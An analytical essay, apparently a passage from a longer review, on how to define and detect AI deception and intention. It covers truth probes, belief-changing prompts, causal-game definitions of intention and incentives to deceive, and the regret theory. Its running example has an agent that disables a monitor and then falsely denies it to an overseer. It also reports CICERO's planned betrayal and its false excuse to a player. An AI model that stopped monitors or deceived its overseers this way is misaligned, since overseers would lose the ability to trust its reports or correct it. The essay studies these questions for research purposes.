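- Uniformity: one method of reading works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model draws on the representation, in the way one would expect of a belief, when it produces its output.

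Accuracy alone does not show that a probe tracks truth, because other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth on any practical test set. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein took probes that were more than 80 per cent accurate on common facts and found that accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when they added negated sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France". Coherence is not enough either, since a probe that tracks what most Westerners believe can be about as consistent as one that tracks truth.

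Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by editing it. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If shifting its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards "false" makes it recommend a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation. Like the behavioural test, however, this one cannot detect use if an agent denies disabling the monitor no matter what, because editing its representation of the monitor's state will not change the denial. Researchers would have to show that the agent uses the representation for some other output, and then assume that it means the same thing when the agent answers the overseer.

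Uniformity matters even more here, because the probe has to learn from settled facts and then work on whether an agent knows that it disabled a monitor. Nobody can train the probe on cases of agents secretly knowing this, since those are the cases in dispute.

The evidence on this is mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that some models lack a consistent truth direction, but more capable models have stronger ones, particularly when sentences contain negations. Its probes, trained on simple statements, also worked on logical combinations, question answering and information supplied in the prompt, which is roughly the transfer an investigator would need.

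Later results are less encouraging. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four fairly small models. In the model they examined most closely, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" classified such sentences almost perfectly from the fourth of 32 layers onward. But between the fourth and tenth layers it got negated sentences almost exactly backwards, apparently because it was detecting whether a sentence contained "not". An investigator who probed "I did not disable the monitor" at those layers could get the wrong answer.

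The problem with negation went away in the middle layers, but a harder one remained. Truth directions became unreliable when the model had to work out intermediate results, as in counting or multi-step arithmetic. To judge whether it disabled the monitor, an agent may have to work out which process its command killed, whether that process was the monitor, and whether the monitor restarted. Poulis and colleagues also found that instructing a model to assess correctness changed the truth direction. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), which studies whether models' answers are correct, found that the directions for different tasks were nearly at right angles, which would explain why a probe trained on one task fails on another.

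The direction can also stay fixed while the positions of statements along it change. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used yes/no questions to look for a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B. They included prompts announcing "opposite day", on which the model should give wrong answers, so that the direction would not merely track the answer the model was about to give. They then replayed conversations in which an AI system claimed to be conscious, or described the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god.

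General science questions stayed roughly where they had been, but questions about the topic of the conversation flipped, so that false answers now lay on the factual side. The model's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78 per cent to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99 to 95 per cent. The effect was stronger in larger models, which makes it less likely that more capable models will solve the problem.

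These flips could mislead an overseer, because the state of the monitor is the kind of thing a conversation is about. If an agent has already denied touching the monitor several times, a probe might classify the next denial as true. Lampinen and colleagues think the flips reflect role-play more than a change of belief. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the representations switched back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. A science-fiction story presented as fiction had much less effect. The researchers did not establish that these representations cause the model's answers, so it is still unclear whether they meet the criterion of use. Herrmann and Levinstein had also left open how stable a belief should be during a conversation.

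*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) suggests why context might matter so much. It analyses a simple mathematical model and shows how a truth direction can arise when the model normalises its activations. This direction lets the model predict learned facts more confidently when the preceding text has been truthful. If truth directions in large models have a similar origin, they may partly reflect the kind of text the model is processing. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that added context changes truth directions in consistent ways that depend on the layer, so researchers may be able to correct for some of the effect.

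A probe may also have nothing to find. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may have no internal feature for discovered attacks, because each one results from its search through possible moves. A model's beliefs could likewise be spread through its computation. On the view of belief that Smith and colleagues favour, an explicit representation may be enough for belief but is not required.

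### Prompts that change what a model believes

Researchers often label a statement as a lie when it contradicts what the model says in a neutral conversation. Smith and colleagues argue that this label can be wrong because the prompt may have changed what the model believes. In one experiment, they told Google's Gemini in its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) that it was Qwen, a model from another developer. Gemini then said it was Qwen, and it generally kept saying so after they told it to stop role-playing and describe itself.

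They contrast this with MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to say false things. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its posture and tone of voice, as if it were writing fiction. After MASK prompts, the same request to stop role-playing almost always brought Gemini back to its real identity. The request also worked when the prompt had told Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen.

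Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself. They reject the explanation that Gemini was only obeying its system prompt, because prompts that made the pretence obvious or assigned an implausible character did not have the same effect. But obedience could still explain the difference, since a model told to pretend can obey a request to stop pretending, while a model told flatly that it is Qwen may treat the same request as irrelevant.

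Acceptance makes this dispute less important. Gemini acts as it would if it had learned that it was Qwen, which satisfies the first clause. Smith and colleagues could get it to revert by presenting convincing evidence that it was not Qwen, which suggests that it also satisfies the second clause. So Gemini has a false belief about its identity, and when it says "I am Qwen" it is mistaken rather than lying.

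Researchers can try to give a model a belief by fine-tuning it on documents from a fictional world in which some claim is true. Smith and colleagues cite work in which this sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, especially when the claim was implausible. To find out whether it had worked, the researchers still needed the same tests of belief that they would use on any other model.

The same mistake is easy to make with a denial. Suppose an agent's system prompt says it has no access to monitoring software, and the agent then runs a broad clean-up command that stops the monitor. When asked, the agent says it could not have touched the monitor. The model is then shown the same command in a new conversation without the system prompt, and it says the command would stop the monitor. The two answers conflict, but the agent may have believed its system prompt. A fairer comparison would keep the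 system prompt and change only what the agent sees about the monitor.

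## Intention as the reason for a choice

An agent can knowingly make a false denial without trying to achieve anything by it. If it denies out of habit and would give the same reply to an overseer who had already promised not to investigate, it does not intentionally cause the overseer's decision.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward and colleagues build their definition of intention in three steps, so that it works for agents that act for several reasons and with uncertain results.

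### One outcome, several reasons, particular settings

In the simplest version of the definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if another action would be just as good for the agent, provided that action were also guaranteed to cause the outcome.

Defining intention as the reason for a choice separates intended results from side effects, even ones the agent foresees. Suppose Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to cause the payment. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

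The same test covers the means to an end. A robot that fetches coffee has to get the beans, run the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. The robot could skip any of these steps that was certain to happen without its help, so it intends all of them, including staying switched on. This matters for deception because an agent that misleads its overseer usually does so as a means to something else.

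The simplest version fails when an agent has more reasons than it needs. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 3 to her and the donation costs her 5, so donating is worth 9 − 5 = 4. If she were certain to get the tax deduction anyway, keeping her money would be worth only 3, and she would still donate. The same is true of the other two benefits, so the simplest version implies that she intends none of them.

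The second step lets the analyst guarantee several outcomes at once. If any two of the benefits are guaranteed, keeping her money is worth 6 to Alice, which is more than donating is worth. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so Alice intends all three. Donating also signs her up to a newsletter. Keeping the money would still be better if the analyst guaranteed the newsletter along with two benefits, but the two benefits are enough on their own. The definition allows no superfluous outcomes among those guaranteed, so it excludes the newsletter.

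The last step excludes outcomes that happen by luck. A spy signals to enemy submarines, hoping to send them into a minefield, which may lie to the east or west. When the mines are in the east, the spy intentionally causes the submarines to go east. But in some settings the signal never arrives and the submarines pick a direction at random. If they happen to pick the minefield, the spy did not intentionally cause this, because it would have happened whatever the spy signalled. The analyst therefore guarantees an outcome only in particular settings, and again in no more of them than necessary.

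### The inequality

We can now write the definition as an inequality. Let π be the policy that the agent follows and π′ a reference policy that it could have followed instead. Let Y be a set of variables and W the settings in which the analyst holds them fixed (each variable can have its own settings). EU stands for the agent's expected utility. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes of Y in the settings W if

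EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y held in W at the values it takes under π)

and no smaller choice of Y or W would make this true.

In the denial game, π is always denying, which earns 2.9, and π′ is honesty. Y contains only the overseer's decision, which is always "continue" when the agent always denies. The analyst can hold that decision fixed in neither setting, in one of them or in both:

| Where the overseer is certain to continue | Expected gain from honesty | At least 2.9? |
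|---|---|---|
| nowhere | 2.8 | no |
| only when the monitor is untouched | 2.8 | no |
| only when the monitor is disabled | 3.0 | yes |
| in both settings | 3.0 | yes, but one setting is superfluous |

As before, when the monitor is disabled, the agent intentionally causes the overseer to continue. When the monitor is untouched, the agent gives the same reply and the overseer makes the same decision, but the agent does not intentionally cause it, because an honest agent would have got that decision too. This result depends on using honesty as the reference policy, and a different reference policy can change it.

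### Stopping a monitor that is in the way

Suppose, as a parallel to the garage fire, that a monitor on a server keeps a file locked and an agent needs that file for its task. The agent stops the monitor, finishes the task and says nothing. The overseer sees an empty log and assumes that nothing happened. If the monitor had been about to stop anyway, the agent would not have needed to stop it, so the agent intends to stop the monitor. But if the overseer had been certain to learn nothing anyway, the agent would still have stopped the monitor to get the file, so the overseer's ignorance is a side effect, like Alice's car. Under the causal-game definition, the agent has not deceived the overseer, even though the log is misleading.

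The verdict changes if the monitor instead blocks the task by alerting the overseer, who then halts it. The agent now needs the overseer not to step in. If the overseer were certain to let the task run, the agent could leave the monitor on, so when it turns the monitor off, it intentionally causes the overseer's inaction. In either case the agent might explain that the monitor was blocking its task, so an investigator would have to find out how the monitor was blocking it.

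Agents may also have mixed motives. Suppose finishing the task is worth 3 to the agent, going unobserved is worth 2, and the effort of stopping the monitor subtracts 1. Stopping the monitor is then worth 4. Leaving it on would be worth 3 if the task were certain to get done anyway, 2 if the agent were certain to go unobserved, and 5 with both guarantees. The agent loses its reason to stop the monitor only when both outcomes are guaranteed, so it intends both.

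If going unobserved is worth only 0.5, stopping the monitor is worth 2.5. Leaving the monitor on would then be the better choice if the task were guaranteed to get done, so the agent welcomes the overseer's ignorance without intending it. This verdict seems right as an account of why the agent acted, but an overseer may find it too lenient.

Criminal law is often less lenient. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) draws on English and American law and discusses a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He doesn't want to kill the passengers, but he knows that they will almost certainly die if the bomb goes off. Lawyers call this oblique intent, and in English law it can be enough for murder. Under Ashton's definition, an agent obliquely intends a side effect if it thinks the effect is almost certain to follow from its action or from the result it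 is aiming at. The bomber therefore intends the deaths even if the bomb was unreliable. Similarly, an agent that runs a command to stop the monitor obliquely intends to keep the overseer uninformed if it knows that stopping the monitor would have that effect, even if the command seldom works.

Ashton also cites a legal argument that, in the tort of deceit, someone who makes a false statement meets the requirement of intent if they know that the other person will almost certainly act on it. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adds foreseen side effects to two formal accounts of intention. The added definitions would make an investigator's job easier because they do not require knowledge of the actor's utility function.

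Whether to count foreseen side effects as intended depends on what the verdict is for. An overseer who wants to know how much harm an agent will knowingly accept should count them. An overseer who wants to predict what the agent will do next needs to know its reasons. For example, an agent that stopped the monitor only to unlock a file will probably leave the next monitor alone if that monitor locks nothing.

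### What the definition repairs

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) introduced the inequality to define which variables an agent intends to *affect*. A doctor who removes part of a cancer patient's lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the doctor did not intend the death. The paper therefore adds that an agent intends to *bring about* a value of a variable only if no other value the agent considers possible would be better for the agent.

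Ward and colleagues give a counterexample to this addition. A recommendation system gains utility when a user watches, and it can make the user watch by showing addictive videos. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the system even more utility, but the system cannot influence this. Since sleep is the best outcome for the system, the older definition implies that the system intends the user to fall asleep. It also implies that the system does *not* intend to keep an awake user watching, although it chose addictive videos for that reason. The newer definition gets both cases right because it holds outcomes fixed in particular settings instead of ranking them.

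The same fault would matter for oversight. Suppose the overseer occasionally goes home early and leaves the agent running all night, which is the agent's best outcome. Under the older definition, an agent that denied disabling the monitor would intend only this rare outcome, and not the overseer's ordinary decision to let it continue.

Both definitions still depend on which variables the analyst puts in the model. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop, where hitting one man will stop it. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for the man dying, someone who diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death. If a single variable covers both, they intend the death too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is appropriate for someone who can't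 imagine the collision without the death. Similarly, an analyst who used one variable for "the monitor is off and the overseer knows nothing" would conclude that the agent intended the overseer's ignorance when it only wanted the file.

Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision is an "actual cause" of that outcome in its subjective model, meaning the causal game as the agent takes it to be. Roughly, an actual cause is something without which the outcome would not have happened. The full definition also covers cases where a backup would have produced the same outcome. If Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw his own if she doesn't, the bottle would have broken without her. She is still the cause, because the definition holds fixed the fact that Billy did not throw, and in that case the bottle would not have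 broken without her throw.

By the theorem, an agent can't intend what it knows it can't influence. But the agent may be wrong about its influence. Suppose the overseer is too busy to investigate anything, but the agent doesn't know this. In the agent's subjective model, an admission leads to an investigation, so the figures are still 2.9, 2.8 and 3.0, and the agent intentionally causes the overseer to continue. In reality, the overseer would have continued whatever it saw. This is only attempted deception, because the denial made no difference and the overseer doesn't believe it.

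Lawyers also hold that intent does not depend on success. This is one of twelve requirements that Ashton collects for a definition of intent that could apply to algorithms. Ward and colleagues discuss seven of them, and their definition meets six. The agent has to foresee the result but need not think it likely, since otherwise a sniper who expected to miss could not intend to hit his target. Intent depends on the agent's own judgement of what will cause what. Someone who intends an end also intends the necessary means. An English court therefore found that a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had intended to corrupt a public official. Intending a future result requires a commitment to future actions, which Ward and colleagues account for by assessing whole policies. Their definition does not meet the requirement that agents can obliquely intend side effects.

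Ashton's own definition of direct intent is too broad if read literally. It includes results that the agent explicitly aims at, but also any foreseeable result that some alternative action would have made less likely. The deaths of the plane's passengers would therefore count as directly intended, since the bomber could have stayed at home, and the separate category of oblique intent would add little.

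Ashton expected algorithms to be easier to judge than people in one respect, because a court could inspect an algorithm's predictions. A trial judge once told a jury that they could not take the top off a man's head and look at his intent. But Ashton noted that some algorithms never explicitly predict the results of their actions, and language models have also proved hard to inspect, as the unreliable probes for truth show. Ward and colleagues accept that examining a real system's subjective model is hard, and offer a second definition that does not require doing so.

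### Intention without utilities

The behavioural definition relies on observing the agent instead of comparing its utilities, so the analyst doesn't have to know them. The analyst guarantees the outcomes in the chosen settings and sees whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller guarantee would have had this effect, the agent behaviourally intends to cause those outcomes. The analyst uses the objective model, which describes the situation as it is.

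Ward and colleagues apply this definition of intention to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. Researchers trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put a coin directly in front of this agent, it still carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course, so it had intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues note that a full check would involve every minimal set of outcomes that includes getting the coin, which is infeasible in practice.

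The behavioural and subjective definitions are provably equivalent under two assumptions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning it maximises its expected utility under every intervention. It must also depart from the reference policy only when it gains by doing so.

The denial game shows why the theorem holds. Suppose that the agent always denies, but switches to honesty once the overseer is guaranteed to continue in the disabled case. Denying still earns 2.9 under this guarantee, and an optimal agent would switch only if honesty earned at least as much, so the inequality holds. Conversely, if the guarantee raises the payoff of honesty above 2.9, an optimal agent has to switch. If the two policies tie, the assumption about the reference policy ensures that it switches.

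For an agent that is only *nearly* optimal, the definitions can give different results. An agent that goes on denying after the guarantee earns 2.9 when it could earn 3.0, a loss of about 3 per cent. It might have missed a small improvement, but the behavioural test would count it as having no intention. The average loss is small because the agent gets 2 instead of 3 only when the monitor is disabled, which happens in one run in ten. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that an agent chooses well in the rare situations that investigators care about.

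### Are language models robustly optimal?

Ward and colleagues say that GPT-4 was arguably close to robustly optimal, because it adapted to changes in its prompt and did well at a wide range of tasks, such as programming and translation. This argument is weak because a model can do well at many tasks without coming close to choosing the best policy under every intervention. Ward and colleagues concede that it is unclear how far the assumption of robust optimality holds for language models.

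They also rely on a theorem from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), which proves that an agent that performs well under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The paper gives the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. To make good decisions there without experimenting, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms. The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's best choice changes across many different interventions, which reveal the probabilities in the model. If an agent is this robust, its subjective model should be close to the objective one, and an analyst can use the objective one in its place.

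But the theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect its utility through the environment. This suits a program that labels images, since the label does not change the picture. Ward and colleagues prove, however, that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. The same condition on the graph applies to an instrumental control incentive, which exists when an agent could gain by controlling a variable on the way to its utility. In the denial game, the agent's report affects the overseer's decision, which affects the agent's utility, so the theorem that assumes no such effect does not apply.

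Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this restriction. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) has since proved a version of the result for agents whose actions affect their environment.

Other work asks for less than robustness to every change. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can pursue long sequences of goals in an environment they observe fully. Let n be the largest number of goals in a sequence, and let δ be the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If an action leads to some result with probability P, one can work out P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

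√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With n = 101 and δ = 0.2, the error for a result with probability 0.5 is at most 0.08. The bound is less useful for rare results. If P is 0.01, the error can be as large as 0.016, so the agent might treat the result as impossible. An agent could be very competent and still not have learned that one denial in a hundred leads to an investigation. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance reveals nothing about these probabilities when an agent pursues only immediate results.

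In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) gets similar results from good *average* performance and allows for agents that act partly at random. Nayebi also proves that an agent that can't observe everything, such as an overseer's private thoughts, still needs a memory that distinguishes situations with clearly different futures. These assumptions fit language models much better.

Nayebi also proves a limit that affects the third step of the definition of intention. Knowing exactly how often each action leads to each outcome does not, in general, determine what would have happened in a *particular* run if the agent had acted differently. Suppose that the overseer continues after 80 per cent of denials and 30 per cent of admissions, and that in one run the agent denies and the overseer continues. The probability that the overseer would have investigated after an admission could be anywhere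 from 62.5 to 87.5 per cent, depending on how many of the overseers who would continue after an admission would also continue after a denial. The problem does not arise if the overseer's response to each report is fixed, as it is in the denial game.

All of these theorems concern what an agent knows. The equivalence theorem also requires the agent to maximise one utility function under every intervention, and an agent can have a good model of the world without doing so. Richens and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that current agents do not satisfy the classical axioms of rationality. A capable language model probably has a useful model of how overseers respond to denials. A change in its behaviour after a guarantee is therefore some evidence of intention, but the theorem does not make it proof.

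### Ambulances, bananas and explosives

Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural definition on GPT-4, a now outdated model. They gave it a prompt, edited the prompt so that some outcome had already happened or was certain to happen, and checked whether the meaning of its reply changed.

In one demonstration, a user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call the emergency services and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek medical help.

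In another demonstration, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". Asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user suggested a banana unprompted, GPT-4 agreed that this was a great choice and stopped hinting. When the user suggested an apple instead, it kept steering them towards a banana. This demonstration, unlike the ambulance one, has a control. The apple case shows that GPT-4 did not stop hinting in the banana case just because the user had named a fruit.

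Ward and colleagues also told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it first had to get the user to say "monkey", and it moved on to "banana" once the user had done so. This is what one would expect if GPT-4 intended the means ("monkey") as well as the end ("banana").

These results are easy to accept because the instructions had already given GPT-4 its goal. It is also hard to say what counts as a change of policy. A model with fixed weights always follows the same rule for turning prompts into replies, so in one sense its policy never changes. A new reply to a new prompt counts as a new policy only if the analyst treats the prompt as describing the agent's environment rather than as one more observation. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how well the concept of a policy fits language models.

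The last demonstration gave a result that is hard to accept. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text into English, and it did, although the text contained instructions for making C-4, an explosive. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Its behaviour changed when the user's knowledge was guaranteed, so by the behavioural definition it had intended to teach the user how to make explosives.

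Ward and colleagues offer two readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised that the text was about C-4 until the user said so. In that case the analyst used the wrong subjective model, and GPT-4 did not intend to teach anyone about explosives. They compare this to a man who, on his way to kill his uncle, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. On the other reading, GPT-4 knew from the start what the text was. Its training had made it both helpful and harmless, and the mention of C-4 made harmlessness outweigh helpfulness. GPT-4 may then have given the instructions intentionally, they say.

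On both readings, the added sentence named the explosive as well as guaranteeing an outcome. A prompt that mentions C-4 without claiming any knowledge of it could test whether the mention alone leads to a refusal. If GPT-4 refused that prompt too, its earlier refusal would not show that it had wanted the user to learn anything, though this result would still not decide between the two readings.

A guarantee given to an agent that has disabled a monitor could have the same defect. Suppose the overseer says, "You can carry on whatever you tell me about the monitor", and the agent, which had denied disabling it, now admits doing so. The agent may have denied it so that it could continue. But the overseer has also drawn attention to the monitor, and that alone may have made the agent more honest. Distinguishing these explanations would require asking about the monitor just as pointedly without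 saying whether the agent may continue.

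## Benefit, incentives and definitions that ask for less

Many accounts of AI deception mention a benefit to the deceiver. The survey *AI Deception* (2025), for instance, describes systems that induce false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit themselves. The three-condition definition for causal games has no clause about benefit, but accounts for it through the test of intention, which compares the agent's expected utility under two policies.

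Suppose the agent in the denial game still gains 1 for a true report but no longer gains anything when the overseer continues. Always denying now earns 0.9 and honesty earns 1.0. The agent might deny anyway, perhaps out of habit, but honesty is already the better policy before the analyst guarantees any outcome. The overseer's decision is therefore not the agent's reason for denying, so the agent does not intentionally cause it.

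### Incentives to control something

An analyst can look for possible benefits before the agent has done anything. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give the exact definition of an instrumental control incentive. Imagine that the agent could choose how its decision affects one variable, X, while the decision's other effects stayed the same. There is an incentive on X if that choice would matter. More exactly, for some alternative decision d and every optimal policy,

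EU(with X as it would be under d) ≠ EU

where both sides are expected utilities under the optimal policy, given what the agent has observed.

This definition covers a single decision-maker, so to apply it to the denial game we have to treat the overseer's policy as a fixed part of the environment. The overseer continues after a denial and investigates after an admission, and the agent's best policy is always to deny. When the monitor is disabled, the agent gets 2 by denying, but it would get 0 if it denied and the overseer responded as though it had admitted. When the monitor is untouched, the payoffs are 3 and 1. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's decision in every run. But under the earlier test of intention, it intentionally causes the overseer to continue only when the monitor is disabled.

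The agent would also be better off if the monitor were always untouched, since its denials would then be true. But it has no instrumental control incentive on the monitor's state, because its report comes too late to change that state. An agent also has no such incentive on a variable that doesn't influence its utility, even if every optimal policy changes that variable as a side effect.

Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive is possible if and only if the graph has a chain of arrows from the decision through the variable to the agent's utility. In their example, a recommendation system earns utility from clicks. The posts it shows influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the system may gain by changing the opinions. It might show posts that stir up strong emotions because emotional users are easier to predict. If the designers instead rewarded the clicks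 that a separate model predicts the user would make with their original opinions, the system would gain nothing by changing those opinions.

An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the graph contains the same chain. Ward and colleagues also prove that any graph with this chain can be given rules and probabilities under which the agent does intentionally cause the outcome. They do this by making the agent's utility depend entirely on the outcome, and the outcome entirely on the agent's decision.

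We can therefore rule out intention when the chain is missing, but finding a chain is not enough to establish it. An incentive is a property of the situation, while intention depends on what a particular agent does in it. An honest agent and one that always denies can face the same overseer and payoffs, yet only one of them acts on the incentive. The graph also does not show how strong the incentive is.

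An agent may answer a questionnaire after its task is over, when the answers affect neither its score nor what happens to it. A false answer would then be intentional deception only if the agent's subjective model still contains a chain from the overseer's reaction to the agent's utility. The model contains such a chain if the agent cares what happens to later copies of itself, or wrongly thinks that its score can still change. An investigator who considers only the agent's actual score and treatment could miss this chain and wrongly rule out intentional deception.

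### An incentive to deceive

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, had earlier defined an incentive to deceive without mentioning belief or intention. They consider a signaller S and a target T at a Nash equilibrium and build the definition in three steps:

- S has an incentive to *influence* T's decision if some policy that is worse for S would have led T, responding as well as it could, to decide differently.
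- S has an incentive to *signal* a variable to T if it has an incentive to influence T's decision but would have none if T could see the variable.
- S has an incentive to *deceive* T about the variable if it has an incentive to signal it and T decides differently from how it would if it could see the variable.

In the denial game, the agent does worse by being honest than by always denying, and honesty would have led the overseer to investigate whenever the monitor was disabled. If the overseer could see the monitor's state, it would ignore the report and investigate when the monitor was disabled. Without seeing it, the overseer continues in that case. The agent therefore has an incentive to deceive the overseer.

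The same holds at the equilibrium where the agent always admits. When the monitor is disabled, the agent's admission is true, but the overseer learns nothing from it and continues. By the 2022 definition, an agent can have an incentive to deceive while telling the truth.

The definition does not require S to gain anything from T's mistake. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system reports whether a diamond is in a vault. It earns 1 for giving an accurate prediction in coordinates too precise for the human to understand, and nothing for saying plainly whether the diamond is there. It gives the coordinates, and the human has to guess. The definition's conditions hold because a plain statement would have informed the human but earned the system less. The human's guess has no effect on the system's utility, so there is no instrumental control incentive and no intention to cause the guess.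 An agent that kept its logs in an unreadable shorthand to save time would be in the same position.

S doesn't need to know the truth either. In another example, an AI system in a nuclear command chain can pass on or withhold an intelligence report that it has not read. Its goal is to prevent a launch. If an incoming attack is unlikely, the human would not launch without the report, so the system withholds it and has an incentive to deceive the human about its contents. If an attack is more likely than not, the human would launch without the report, so the system passes it on and has no such incentive.

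Ward and colleagues deliberately define deception broadly, arguing that this is useful where people need strong assurance that a system is not deceptive in any way. They add that a definition based on honesty (whether a system accurately signals its own beliefs) would exclude the unread report, but a system could satisfy it by manipulating its own beliefs. The breadth of their own definition is a drawback for an investigator asking why an agent made a particular denial. The paper's one result of practical use to overseers is that nobody has an incentive to deceive a target about something the target already observes. An independent view of the monitor that the agent can't tamper with would therefore remove the agent's incentive to deceive overseers about the monitor.

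### Whose benefit?

"Benefit" can refer to the agent's utility in the run, a goal stated in its prompt, reward from past training, or a loss to the target. The test of intention uses only the agent's utility, which a transcript does not record.

The goal in the prompt is easy to find in a transcript, but it may not be the agent's whole utility. If the prompt tells an agent to tidy up a server and the agent, after finishing the work, falsely denies having stopped the monitor, the denial does not advance the stated goal. The agent may have had another aim, or none. An analyst who took the prompt's goal as the agent's whole utility would therefore rule out intention too quickly.

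Past reward can explain why an agent makes false denials even if the agent isn't seeking reward now. Suppose the people who rated its answers during training preferred reassuring ones. The agent may go on reassuring an overseer who isn't rating anything and would rather hear bad news, even if it gains nothing by doing so.

The target's loss is the basis of the regret theory in Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*. In their example, Sam is selling a house and can tell Luca about some of its features, and Luca decides whether to arrange a viewing. The theory compares how well Luca does after listening to Sam with how well Luca would have done without the conversation:

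regret = expected reward from acting on prior beliefs − expected reward after hearing the speaker

The speaker is deceptive if regret is positive, altruistic if it is negative, and neutral if it is zero. The speaker's beliefs and wants don't matter, so Sam can be deceptive by passing on a surveyor's mistake.

This theory and the three-condition definition give different results in the denial game. When the monitor is disabled and the agent says nothing, the overseer still thinks it 90 per cent likely that the monitor is untouched, so it continues and gains 0. After a false denial it also continues and gains 0. Regret is zero, so the denial is neutral under this theory. If the overseer had been suspicious enough to investigate when the agent said nothing, it would have gained 1, and its regret from trusting the denial would have been 1.

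The disagreement arises because the regret theory compares the denial with saying nothing, whereas the test of intention in the denial game compares it with honesty. Honesty seems the better comparison when an overseer has asked a direct question, because the overseer is relying on the answer to reveal the rare cases where something went wrong. The overseer does lose by that comparison, since it would gain 1 in every run with an honest agent but gains 0.9 on average with one that always denies. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that truthful signalling is best for the target, provided the signaller affects the target's utility only through the target's decision.

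Abdulhai and colleagues also allow the listener's "reward" to be the accuracy of their beliefs, and they tested which kind of loss better matches people's judgements. Fifty people rated the deceptiveness of 1,500 interactions on a five-point scale. The interactions were about buying a house, getting advice from a nutritionist and making small talk with a colleague. The correlations with the human ratings were:

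| Measure | House | Nutrition | Small talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| loss in the listener's task | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| loss in accuracy of belief | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| both combined | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

In all three situations, people's ratings followed the damage to belief more closely than the practical loss. The combined measure matched the ratings best, but the researchers fitted it by regression, which gave it an advantage. The correlations for nutrition and small talk are modest, so people were probably also responding to something neither measure captures, possibly what the speaker seemed to be trying to do.

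### Definitions based on behaviour and effects

Some definitions of deception don't depend on the agent's beliefs. The survey *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than saying what is true. An AI system can meet this definition without literally having beliefs or goals. Its behaviour only has to follow a regular pattern that tends to produce false beliefs and makes sense as a way of promoting some other outcome, often one connected with the system's training.

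Their best-known example is CICERO, a program that Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*, in which players form and break alliances. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England its support if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues point out that CICERO can't simply have changed its mind, because the order of the messages shows that it planned the betrayal before it made the promise.

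In another of their examples, CICERO went offline for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. This example is harder to interpret because the message alone does not show whether the reply helped CICERO by making it seem human or was just the kind of thing a human player would say.

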